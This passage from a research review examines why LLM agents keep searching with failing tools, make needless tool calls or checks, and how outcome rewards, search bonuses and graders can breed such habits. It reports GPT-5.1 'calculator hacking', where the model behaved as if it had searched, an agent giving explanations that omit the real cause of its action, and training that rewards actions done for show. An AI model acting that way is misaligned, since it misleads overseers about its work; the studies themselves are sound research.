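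Zhang and colleagues recorded how the agent judged a result by copying the conversation at that point and asking the copy whether the last result had been useful. The copy could answer only USEFUL or USELESS. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run.

Every agent whose judgements were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. When they first saw a relevant paragraph, most agents called it useful 77 to 98 per cent of the time, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called it useful only 57 per cent of the time. When the open models commented on a result in their own reasoning, the comment matched their answer to the side question in 87 to 96 per cent of cases, so the side question did not create these judgements.

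The agents rarely stopped searching even when they recognised that their searches were failing. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7 per cent of questions and searched on the rest until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284 such questions, but when the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. In one run it dismissed every result as irrelevant and recalled a relevant fact from memory at its sixth step, but still searched until the end.

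Both exceptions were partial. Claude Sonnet 5 used up its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where it had reached five useless results. Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search, answered on 29 of 165, but it also called 89 per cent of genuine results useless, so we can learn little from its judgements.

An agent might also stop late in a run just because it is running out of actions. To separate this from a response to the evidence, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step in two cases: when the agent had judged every result so far useless, and when it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that gives up on a tool because failures have piled up should answer more often in the first case, while one that responds only to the number of steps should answer equally often in both.

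The four open models (three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the larger Qwen3-32B) answered less often after the unbroken run, by 2 to 11 percentage points. That can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless result while holding earlier useful results constant. For the three smaller models, each one lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points, so repeated failures had almost no influence on when they stopped.

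The pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. It weakened somewhat when the failed searches returned paragraphs on the right topic, which are harder to dismiss. The open models rated 84 to 97 per cent of these paragraphs useless, and after five such ratings they answered 2 to 23 per cent of the questions. The experiment did not cover partial or outdated information, which real tools also return when they fail.

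### Telling agents when to stop, and making them stop

The basic prompt didn't include the agent's action limit or the rule that an unanswered question would count as wrong. An agent that doesn't know these things has some reason to keep searching, so Zhang and colleagues added more information in steps.

Allowing the models to answer from memory changed little for two of the smaller ones. Qwen3-8B did stop earlier, but at the wrong times. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing a genuine result.

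The smaller models did answer when they were told the action limit, shown a countdown and warned about unanswered questions. But when the tool was failing, between half and four-fifths of their answers came at the last possible action. When the limit rose from 8 actions to 16, they typically answered at the sixteenth. They made about twice as many tool calls and gained almost nothing in accuracy.

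The experimenters also wrote a stopping rule into the prompt, telling the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, and the other two models did not. Giving the three smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them use the count to decide when to stop. Those models also kept answering at the deadline when each call carried a penalty of 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1 point. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted strongly to the penalty and answered 98.5 per cent of the questions where the tool was failing, but its stopping still depended little on the results it had seen.

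Under the enforced rule, the harness disables searching once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, so the agent can only give its final answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six versions of the task.

| Model | Basic prompt | Limit stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
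| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1 | not run | 59.8 |

Enforcing the rule helped all five models. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 on only 100 questions. Its score rose from 40 to 51 per cent with a failing tool, but its gain of about 2 points across all six versions was not statistically significant. Telling the models the limit worked about as well as enforcing the rule for three models, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too early. But when the limit doubled, agents under the enforced rule still stopped at the same point, while agents told only the limit stopped later.

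The agent's own judgement could be replaced with a crude program that labelled a result useless when it shared few words with the question. This worked about as well as asking the agent the side question. The harness could also extract the agent's judgement from the reasoning that most of the models wrote anyway, which avoided the extra queries.

However, a tool that has failed five times may still recover. In a further test where the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the enforced rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0 to 19.7 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7 to 29.0. A sixth search is therefore not strictly needless, since its result could change what the agent should do. It was a poor choice in the main experiment, where no tool recovered after more than three failures. When the smaller models reached five useless results there, they succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time if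 they answered at once and at most 7 per cent if they continued.

### What a model's internal state reveals before it acts

Deciding whether to call a tool is harder than judging a search result the agent can already read, because the agent has to predict whether it would get the answer right without the tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this decision in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Its tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as tracing a program, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy calculation might be 20 + 20, while a hard one multiplies numbers in the trillions. Without tools, the six models they tested solved an average of 69 per cent of easy tasks, 54 per cent of medium ones and 16 per cent of hard ones.

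Given tools and a neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of easy tasks without tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the same tasks, but many of these may have been worthwhile because it could solve only 37 per cent of easy tasks without tools.

Sun and colleagues then looked for signs inside each model that it needed tools. They had the model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and noted which ones it failed. They also recorded its internal activity at the last word of the prompt, before it had written anything. They used these recordings to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activity values, to predict these failures. When given two new tasks, one that the model failed without tools and one that it solved, the probe scored the failed task higher 89 to 96 per cent of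 the time, depending on the model.

The models' behaviour reflected this distinction much less. Sun and colleagues compared several prompts that discouraged tool use with a method that uses the probe's output to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. Software inserts a sentence stating either that the model can answer directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. The table shows the average change from the neutral prompt across the six models.

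| Intervention | Easy tasks: calls per task | Easy tasks: accuracy (points) | Hard tasks: calls per task | Hard tasks: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.3 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
| Use no tools | −0.72 | −18.1 | −0.69 | −41.4 |
| Reply opened according to the probe | −0.66 | −1.1 | −0.24 | −0.8 |

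Asking models to use tools only when necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive did reduce calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Using this prompt to cut the average by one call per task would lower accuracy by about 11 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones. Some of that difference is unavoidable because tools help more on hard tasks, but a model that could tell hard tasks from easy ones would have kept nearly all its calls on the hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B, however, made fewer calls and became slightly more accurate when told to use tools sparingly.

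Asking the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool removed more calls from easy tasks, but it also cut calls on hard ones. Both Llama models almost entirely stopped making valid calls. They wrote that they would use a tool without producing a usable request, so Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent.

The probe-based method made 38 per cent fewer calls and scored an average of 1.7 points lower. Results varied by model, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2. On Qwen3-4B, the probe also worked better than asking the model whether it could solve the task unaided. When both methods were set to allow about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4 per cent with the probe and 87.1 per cent with the model's answer.

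It is debatable whether the models "know" what the probe detects. The probe learned from hundreds of recorded successes and failures, and it could be responding to visible features of a task, such as the length of the numbers. A model could register that a sum is long without representing anything about its own ability to solve it. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and it was somewhat less useful than the first at a similar number of calls, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out the influence of visible features.

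Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured need more strictly in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters attempted each question ten times without tools, and a tool counted as necessary if any attempt failed. The models' choices about whether to use a tool disagreed with this standard on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of factual questions.

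The models both made unnecessary tool calls and skipped necessary ones. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary calculator call on 38.2 per cent of the arithmetic problems and skipped a necessary one on 3.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary call on 39.0 per cent and made an unnecessary one on 15.0 per cent. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. The models' choices were not random, though. The counts imply that Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 76 per cent of the problems where it needed it and on 45 per cent of those where it did not.

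Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a call was needed and another to predict whether the model would make one. In the two models where they traced individual cases, most errors occurred when the first probe was right and the model did the opposite. They call this a knowing-doing gap. Each probe picked out a direction in the model's internal activity, and the two directions were almost perpendicular near the point where the model produces its next word. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representation of need no longer affects its decision. This is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

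Cheng and colleagues corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of a model's wrong choices by pushing its internal activity along the direction linked to calling a tool, which shows that this signal affects the decision. They could not run an equivalent test on the model's estimate of whether it needs a tool, because that estimate has no directly observable output, so the evidence linking it to the knowing-doing gap is only correlational.

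The models answered poorly when asked directly whether a tool was necessary. Llama-3.1-8B said that no factual question required one, although it had failed at least one of its ten attempts on 28 per cent of them. Asking also changed the models' decision to call a tool in 18 to 49 per cent of cases. Agents thus seem much better at recognising that a result is useless than at reporting in advance whether they need a tool.

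### Inspecting a key that the agent has already identified

An extra call might have helped in the search and tool-use experiments, but *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) used a check that could not help. The agent had to open a simulated door, and its instructions included an up-to-date register showing which key worked. The instructions also explained that nothing would change, that inspecting a key would only repeat the information in the register, and that the agent could open the door directly.

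Yin created 48 layouts of keys and ran the agent on each one with and without a short exchange before the task. In the exchange, which Yin wrote in advance in Chinese, the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood." The agent began by inspecting the working key in 14 of the 48 sessions without the exchange and in none of the 48 sessions with it. It opened the door in every session and used the same key in both sessions of each pair, so comparing only the results would have shown no difference.

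In 3 of the 14 sessions with an inspection, the agent had correctly named the working key before checking it. The short exchange about penguins also affected what the agent wrote. The agent named the working key in its first reply in 47 of 48 sessions with the exchange and 21 of 48 without it. Yin's main planned comparison, between the short exchange and several paragraphs about penguins, showed no difference because the agent made no inspections after either.

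In a follow-up with two working keys, Yin varied only the order of the two tools in the agent's instructions. The agent inspected a key first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. Yin then chose four completed sessions and asked the agent twice about each why it had taken its first step. The agent cited caution when it had inspected a key first, and the register when it had opened the door directly. None of its eight explanations mentioned the order of the tools.

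The task is artificial, and all the sessions used one model with its extended reasoning switched off. The provider calls the model "deepseek-flash", and Yin does not report its size. Yin did not measure how long the effect of the exchange lasts, and an unfinished experiment left it unclear whether the topic, the acknowledgement or simply the presence of earlier messages mattered. The menu comparison had only 12 pairs. The results show that irrelevant details can switch a needless check on and off in this model, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

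Irrelevant text can also make other models check their reasoning less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed long passages of Shakespeare before mathematics and science problems, or embedded the problems in other contexts, and found that five models wrote up to 74 per cent less reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, adding Shakespeare shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12 per cent. It shortened the reasoning after that answer, where most double-checking occurs, by 36 per cent. The paper also tested whether the context itself suppressed checking, by cutting the last few words from nearly finished reasoning and letting the model continue. The model stopped reasoning at once in 21 per cent of cases when the problem stood alone, and in 46 per cent when a long irrelevant passage preceded it.

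These checks were part of the model's written reasoning, and a model may handle tool calls differently. The checks also appear to have been useful, because accuracy usually fell when the reasoning got shorter. With the Shakespeare passage in its context, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 73.8 to 64.0 per cent. Irrelevant context can therefore suppress useful checks as well as needless ones.

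### Which explanations fit?

The agents had called the failed tool's results useless, so misjudged evidence cannot explain most of their searching with it. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that agents judge the outcome of a search less objectively when they issued the query themselves. In its experiment, models saw irrelevant search results, presented either as the product of their own query or as material from outside. They failed to reject the results significantly more often when the query was their own. But the test scored whether the models next opened a page or searched again, so it does not separate a distorted judgement from a failure to act on a sound one. The agents in the failing-tool experiment had also written their own queries, and they still judged the results accurately.

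An agent could judge every result correctly and still be too optimistic about the next search. The failing-tool study tested this by asking three models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, so optimism may partly explain why it kept going. The other two often continued even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

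Misjudgement is still a plausible explanation for unnecessary calculator calls and searches on easy questions. Models judged their own limits poorly when asked, and the probes do not establish that the models have a better estimate of those limits that they could act on.

Reasonable caution accounts for some of the persistence. A tool can recover, and when calls are free and the agent knows its deadline, waiting until the last action does not reduce accuracy. Caution explains less well how the smaller models behaved once each call had a price, or why the number of accumulated failures made no difference to their behaviour. In the door task, caution could not justify the inspection if the agent accepted its instructions as true. Something like misplaced caution may still have contributed, because in an earlier version the agent inspected the working key in 8 of 20 sessions when the older records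 named a different key, and in 2 of 20 when they agreed. But the inspections disappeared after a remark about penguins, which would be unlikely if they came from a settled policy of caution.

That sensitivity to wording and layout is the best-established cause of the agent's checks in the door task, where Yin changed one detail and kept the rest fixed. It explains what makes the agent more likely to check on a given occasion, but not why the agent is inclined to check at all.

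Habit could explain that inclination. An agent that has learned to call a tool whenever one is available, or to look before it acts, would behave much as these agents did. One variant of the failing-tool experiment fits this account for some models. The agent had a second search tool that worked, and its instructions suggested using it when the first was no help. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically switched after the first useless result. But by the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 per cent of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 49 per cent. Training may have taught such habits, but none of these experiments compared a model before and after such training.

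These studies test a wish to look careful less than any other explanation. Some details count against deliberate performance as the main cause. An agent trying to impress a reader would have little reason to write that its results were useless and then request more of them, and it is hard to see why its interest in looking careful should depend on which tool comes first in a list. These details do not count against a habit that training reinforced because checks looked careful to a grader, since any kind of cue could trigger such a habit. The agent's appeals to caution do not settle the question either, because they omit a cause that Yin had shown to matter. To distinguish an action done for show from an ordinary habit, an experiment must change who will see the work, or how they will judge it, while keeping the task the same.

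## Does rewarding only the final result teach needless actions?

Rewarding only the final result doesn't directly teach needless actions, because an action that doesn't affect the chance of success is strengthened about as often as it is weakened. But this training doesn't penalize needless actions either, and they can become more common for other reasons, such as habits the agent picked up on tasks where they helped. The experiments fit this account better than the claim that outcome rewards cause overuse. One model's tool calls tripled during training on outcomes alone, but a larger model ended the same training making fewer calls on easy problems than it had at the start. Rewarding tool calls themselves is a much more direct cause of overuse.

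### How one score reaches every action

At each step, a language model gives every possible next action a probability that depends on the history of the run. Policy gradient methods adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, which they estimate from sample runs:

∇J = E[ Σ_t A · ∇ log π(a_t | h_t) ]

J is the expected reward, h_t is the history before step t, a_t is the action the agent took, and π(a_t | h_t) is the agent's probability of taking that action given that history. A is the advantage, or how much better the run scored than a baseline. The update raises the probability of every action in a run if the run's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

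Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. It takes the baseline from other attempts at the same task. The agent makes several attempts, and attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to use visual tools, is a typical recent example of rewarding only the final result. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, including an answer the scoring program can't parse. The training update covers only the text the model wrote, not the tools' output.

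Suppose that an agent makes four attempts at the leap-year bug in the booking site, and that the tests are deterministic.

| Run | Actions | Reward | Advantage of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search, read, correct edit, test, same test again, submit | 1 | +1 |
| B | Search, read, correct edit, test, submit | 1 | +1 |
| C | Search, read, faulty edit, submit | 0 | −1 |
| D | Search, read the wrong file, faulty edit, submit | 0 | −1 |

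The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each advantage is +1 or −1. The second test in run A gets +1 although it could not have given the agent any information. In run C, the search and the reading that found the right file get −1 because the agent later made a mistake. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) describes this type of signal as stable but coarse-grained. *VideoTIR* (2026) makes the same point by comparing two successful sequences of tool calls, A → A → B and A → B, which can earn the same reward although the first contains a redundant call.

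### Why a useless action gets no consistent push

Training on runs A and B together doesn't teach the agent to favor testing twice. The runs have the same history up to the first passing test, after which the agent tested again in run A and submitted in run B. Both choices got +1, and because probabilities have to sum to one, pushing both up equally leaves the balance between them unchanged.

The pushes also balance when the agent already prefers one choice. Suppose that after a passing test it repeats the test 80 per cent of the time and submits 20 per cent of the time, with the same result either way. Training then strengthens repeating four times as often as submitting. However, each push is proportional to one minus the action's current probability, which is 0.2 for repeating and 0.8 for submitting. The two totals are 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8, so they cancel.

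In general, the expected push on an action *a* after history *h* is proportional to

π(a | h) × [Q(h, a) − V(h)]

where Q is the average advantage when the agent takes that action and V is the average over everything it might do at that point. If the action does not change the chance of success, Q equals V and the expected push is zero.

The comparison must be between choices that follow the same history. Agents may repeat a test mostly after it has passed, which would make repeated tests more common in successful runs. Repetition would then correlate with success across whole runs, but training would not reward it on average, because submitting at the same point would have succeeded just as often.

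Some useless actions lower the chance of success, for example by using up a limited number of turns or filling the context with distracting text. An outcome reward discourages those. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, saw this happen in two models that answer questions about images and can call a tool to enlarge part of an image. They rewarded only correct answers. For questions that a model could answer without the tool, they measured how often it answered incorrectly after calling the tool. This rate fell from 39.8 to 4.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with the tool, and from 15.7 to 6.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL, which did.

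The same training did much less to teach useful calls. Across three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool both before and after training, and still failed them after training when the tool was available. It had not called the tool on 271 of them. Ma and colleagues examined 100 of these 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82. This is evidence against the idea that outcome rewards generally teach models to call tools too much.

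### How waste can grow anyway

Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy calls a tool whenever the gain in the probability of a correct answer exceeds the penalty for the call, measured in the same units as the reward. An outcome reward sets that penalty to zero, so even a small gain justifies a call. In the flaky-test example, an agent with no penalty for tests would do best to keep testing until it reached some limit, well past the two runs that were worthwhile with a penalty.

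Zeng and colleagues illustrate the argument with a gain of 1 in 10,000. A gain that small would matter in theory but hardly in practice, because training would need hundreds of millions of runs to distinguish it from chance. Their training used roughly 400,000 runs, if their stated batch size counts problems rather than attempts. At that scale, a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point could have a steady effect.

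The same model handles every task, so an update that makes it search more on hard questions can also make it search more on easy ones. If all four attempts at an easy task succeed, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. An outcome reward is therefore least able to correct needless actions on easy tasks, where they are most obvious.

**Sampling noise** can make a single update reinforce a needless action even when the average effect over many updates is zero. Suppose each run in a group of four has an even chance of including a pointless extra test, and two of the runs succeed. In 5 cases out of 16, the extra test will be more common among the successes, so the update strengthens it. In another 5 it will be more common among the failures, so the update weakens it, and in the remaining 6 there is no difference. The noise is worse when successes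 are rare. If only one run in four succeeds, every action in that run gets an advantage of +1.73, including any needless ones. Noise can leave one trained model with a habit that another lacks, but it can't explain a rise in needless actions that recurs across many training runs.

The original version of GRPO divides each run's contribution by the run's length, which is called length normalisation. Suppose an agent is certain to fail and can either stop after 5 actions or make 15 more useless searches first. Each action gets −1/5 if it stops but only −1/20 if it continues, so training favours continuing. When success is certain, training favours the shorter run instead. Verma notes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) that a variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias. The bias can't account for the results of Zeng and colleagues or Ma and colleagues, because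 both teams averaged over all the text in a batch or group instead of within each run.

None of these four mechanisms depends on appearances, so a habit they produce may be wasteful, but it is not an action for show. Once a person or an AI grader scores how the work looks, training can reward actions for show.

### Paying for the search itself

A process reward can directly reinforce activity. Suppose training adds 0.1 to the reward for each search. Of four runs, one successful run and one failed run make two searches each, and the other successful run and failed run make six each. The table shows how the advantages change.

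| Run | Reward for result only | Advantage | Reward with search bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 2 searches | 1 | +1 | 1.2 | +0.56 |
| Success, 6 searches | 1 | +1 | 1.6 | +1.30 |
| Failure, 2 searches | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.30 |
| Failure, 6 searches | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.56 |

The four extra searches now raise a run's advantage by 0.74 whether or not the run succeeds. This increase does not average out, and it would be just as large if all the extra searches were identical.

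Some real training schemes use rewards of this type. *SEARL* (2026) combines a reward for solving the task with smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including one for a tool call that runs successfully and returns valid output. As described, the tool-call reward does not depend on whether the output is useful. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent according to how much of a reference list its tool calls cover. It notes that this "incentivizes verbosity", because each extra call is another chance to match an item on the list, and it adds a penalty for calls beyond a set number.

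Ma and colleagues tested a milder version by training the same two image models again with a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, whether or not it could answer the question alone. It corrected more of its mistakes with the tool, but also got more questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

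GRPO's normalisation can magnify even a small bonus for using a tool, such as 0.1 beside a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If all four runs are correct and two of them used the tool, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. The advantages are again +1 for the first two and −1 for the others, a gap as large as the one between success and failure in the booking example. The bonus therefore has the strongest effect on easy questions, which need the tool least.

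Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a widely used product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search, which the paper calls "calculator hacking". A forum user, Jayjader, quotes an explanation that a bug in training accidentally rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If this second-hand explanation is right, training taught the model to look as if it had searched.

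### A training run in which tool calls tripled

The main evidence that outcome rewards increase tool use comes from Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on examples of solving mathematics problems with code, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on the AIME competition problems used for validation. Calls also rose in the other two models, fastest in the smallest.

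They then continued training the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models with a reward that also counted efficiency. A wrong answer earned −1, and a correct one earned 1 minus 0.05 for each tool call, up to 16 calls. A correct answer with 16 calls still earned 0.2, so the model could not increase its reward by skipping calls it needed to solve a problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with calls per problem in brackets.

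| Model | Grade-school problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 60.7 (1.5) | 10.4 (1.4) | 2.9 (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome reward | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, efficiency reward added | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| 32B, original | 91.4 (1.0) | 23.3 (1.4) | 15.0 (1.4) |
| 32B, outcome reward | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| 32B, efficiency reward added | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

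Across the three sets of problems, the efficiency reward cut the 7B model's average number of calls by two-thirds, from 5.1 to 1.7. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, though Zeng and colleagues say the reward did not compromise accuracy. Almost all of the fall came from a 4.2-point drop on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, too few to establish whether the drop is real. The reward also cut the 32B model's calls by more than half, and that model's average accuracy rose slightly.

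On the validation problems, the efficiency reward cut the 7B model's tool calls from 6.8 to 2.8. This reversed almost nine-tenths of the earlier rise with little loss of accuracy, so most of that rise was probably not useful learning. The model did just as well on the grade-school problems with 0.3 calls as with 2.2, and just as well on AIME 2025 with 2.5 calls as with 8.6. On AIME 2024, some of the calls it gave up may have been helping.

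But calls that a model no longer needs after training may still have helped it learn. The efficiency runs started from models that had already finished training on outcomes alone. By then, a model might have learned to work out without code what it had previously used code for, or learned which calls were worth making. The experiment does not show whether a model penalized for its calls from the beginning would have become as accurate. The extra training could also have offset some of the accuracy lost to the penalty.

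The rise in calls also doesn't explain all of the rise in accuracy. In the image experiments, most of the improvement appeared even when the model had no tool. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 48.4 to 63.4 per cent without the tool and from 41.9 to 65.4 per cent with it.

Zeng and colleagues also estimated a reasonable upper limit on calls from the number each model had needed for correct answers before reinforcement learning. The trained models consistently exceeded it, which suggests that the extra calls were excessive. However, the limit comes from a weaker model, and problems that only the trained model can solve may need more calls.

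The 32B model's results are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. After fine-tuning and outcome training, it made half as many tool calls as the original model on grade-school problems and two to three times as many on competition problems. An agent learning to use its tool where it helped would change in this way. The 7B model also added more calls on the harder problems, but it added calls on the easy ones too.

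Their comparison of existing models is also inconclusive. The four models with reinforcement learning for tool use averaged 1.42 tool calls on simple problems, against 0.86 for general open models. Nearly all of that gap comes from ReTool-32B, since the other three average 0.87. Zeng and colleagues' own 32B model followed the ReTool recipe but made only 0.5 calls on grade-school problems, compared with about 3 for ReTool-32B. Models trained with outcome rewards can therefore differ widely in how often they call tools.

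### Searches triggered by an irrelevant label

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a habit in an agent, and it spread to tasks where it didn't help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is useful. The basic reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. In each experiment, they added a cue, such as a label naming a web index as the question's source, to every factual question and none of the mathematics problems. After training, they gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue.

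The table shows how often the agent searched the web on these problems, in per cent. DeepMath is the harder collection that supplied the training problems, and GSM8K is the grade-school collection.

| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| "Reference" label | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

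The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on grade-school problems. When the agent trained on the same questions without any cue, it searched on fewer than 4 per cent of the mathematics problems, even when the test included the cue. Outcome training alone therefore produced very few needless searches here, although half of the training questions rewarded searching.

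The policy gradient explains how the cue came to influence the agent. Searching raised the chance of answering a factual question correctly, so training reinforced searching, and the cue was in the history each time. The training data did not distinguish "search when the question is factual" from "search when the cue is present". Training also never penalised searching when a mathematics problem had the cue, because the agent first saw that combination in the test. When Yang and colleagues added the formatting cue to some mathematics problems, so that only 70 per cent of the questions with the cue were factual, the effect disappeared. At 80 per cent, it was still about 12 points on DeepMath.

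In the reverse experiment, cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, appeared on all the mathematics problems, but they did not make the agent run noticeably more Python on factual questions. During training, accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics had stayed between 45 and 50. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes attached only to a tool that the agent has learned to use well. The formula would predict this, because if running Python hardly changed the chance of success, training did not consistently push the agent towards running it when the cue appeared.

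The cues' meaning also affected the results. When the programming cues accompanied the factual questions instead, they raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. But the experiment used only two tools, so it can't separate the effect of the agent's skill with a tool from the effects of other differences between searching and programming. Each condition also had only one training run of 30 steps, so sampling noise could have affected the effect sizes and the apparent threshold between 70 and 80 per cent.

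Yang and colleagues removed the habit by penalising unnecessary tool calls. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and judged whether each call was necessary. Each call it judged unnecessary reduced the reward by 0.5, so two cancelled the reward for a correct answer. With the web-index label present, searches fell from 22.6 per cent to zero on DeepMath and from 40.1 to 0.2 per cent on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 83.0 to 92.8 per cent.

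This penalty may also remove useful actions. The judge was instructed to count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and to count double-checking as unnecessary. By that standard, a first test of the booking patch would be unnecessary whenever the patch was right. The agent could also lose 0.5 for looking up a fact it only half remembered. Yang and colleagues do not report how the penalty affected accuracy or searching on the factual questions, so the agent may have become better at recognising when to search or just reluctant to search at all.

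### One practitioner's search agent

A chapter in Verma's book describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained without rewards for its behaviour. The full reward combined the correctness of the answer with other terms, such as whether the answer rested on the retrieved text and whether the agent had made too many searches. Without the behavioural terms, the agent issued many redundant queries and its answers got no better.

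Verma's explanation, like the argument about small benefits, is that extra searches occasionally help and rarely do harm, so their number gradually rises unless something discourages them. But the chapter gives no search counts, and the run it is based on removed all the behavioural terms at once. That run also collapsed, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. The agent may therefore have searched repeatedly because training had broken down, rather than because correct answers were rewarded.

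A better test would have removed only the penalty for searching. Verma began one but paused it at around step 250, and the book lists its result as pending. The chapter is evidence that search spamming occurs in practice, but it can't show that the missing penalty caused it. Verma also warns that the behaviour is easy to miss, because on a simple dashboard a rising number of searches looks like an agent working hard.

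## Do people and AI graders mistake activity for progress?

Both people and AI graders sometimes mistake activity for progress. In experiments, people valued identical results more when they watched a website work for them, and AI graders passed failed runs because the agent described progress it had not made. But seeing the work lowered people's ratings when the result was plainly bad, and some AI graders prefer short answers to padded ones. Graders could plausibly teach agents to act for show, but none of these experiments showed a grader's impression leading an agent to take a needless action in ordinary use.

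### From an impression to a habit

Outcome rewards take no account of how the work looks, so the argument that agents learn to act for show needs a person or an AI grader in the training. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator can't cheaply check the result, so it relies on other signs of quality.
2. Visible effort is one of those signs, so a run that shows more effort gets a higher rating.
3. The rating enters the agent's training, or helps a developer decide which model to release.
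4. The habit carries over to real use, including tasks that nobody grades.

Suppose two agents repair the booking site with identical patches, but one runs the full test suite three extra times. A reviewer who tries to book 29 February will find that both patches work and call it a tie, but a reviewer who only reads the records may prefer the agent that tested more. If that preference becomes a reward, the policy gradient steadily makes the extra runs more likely.

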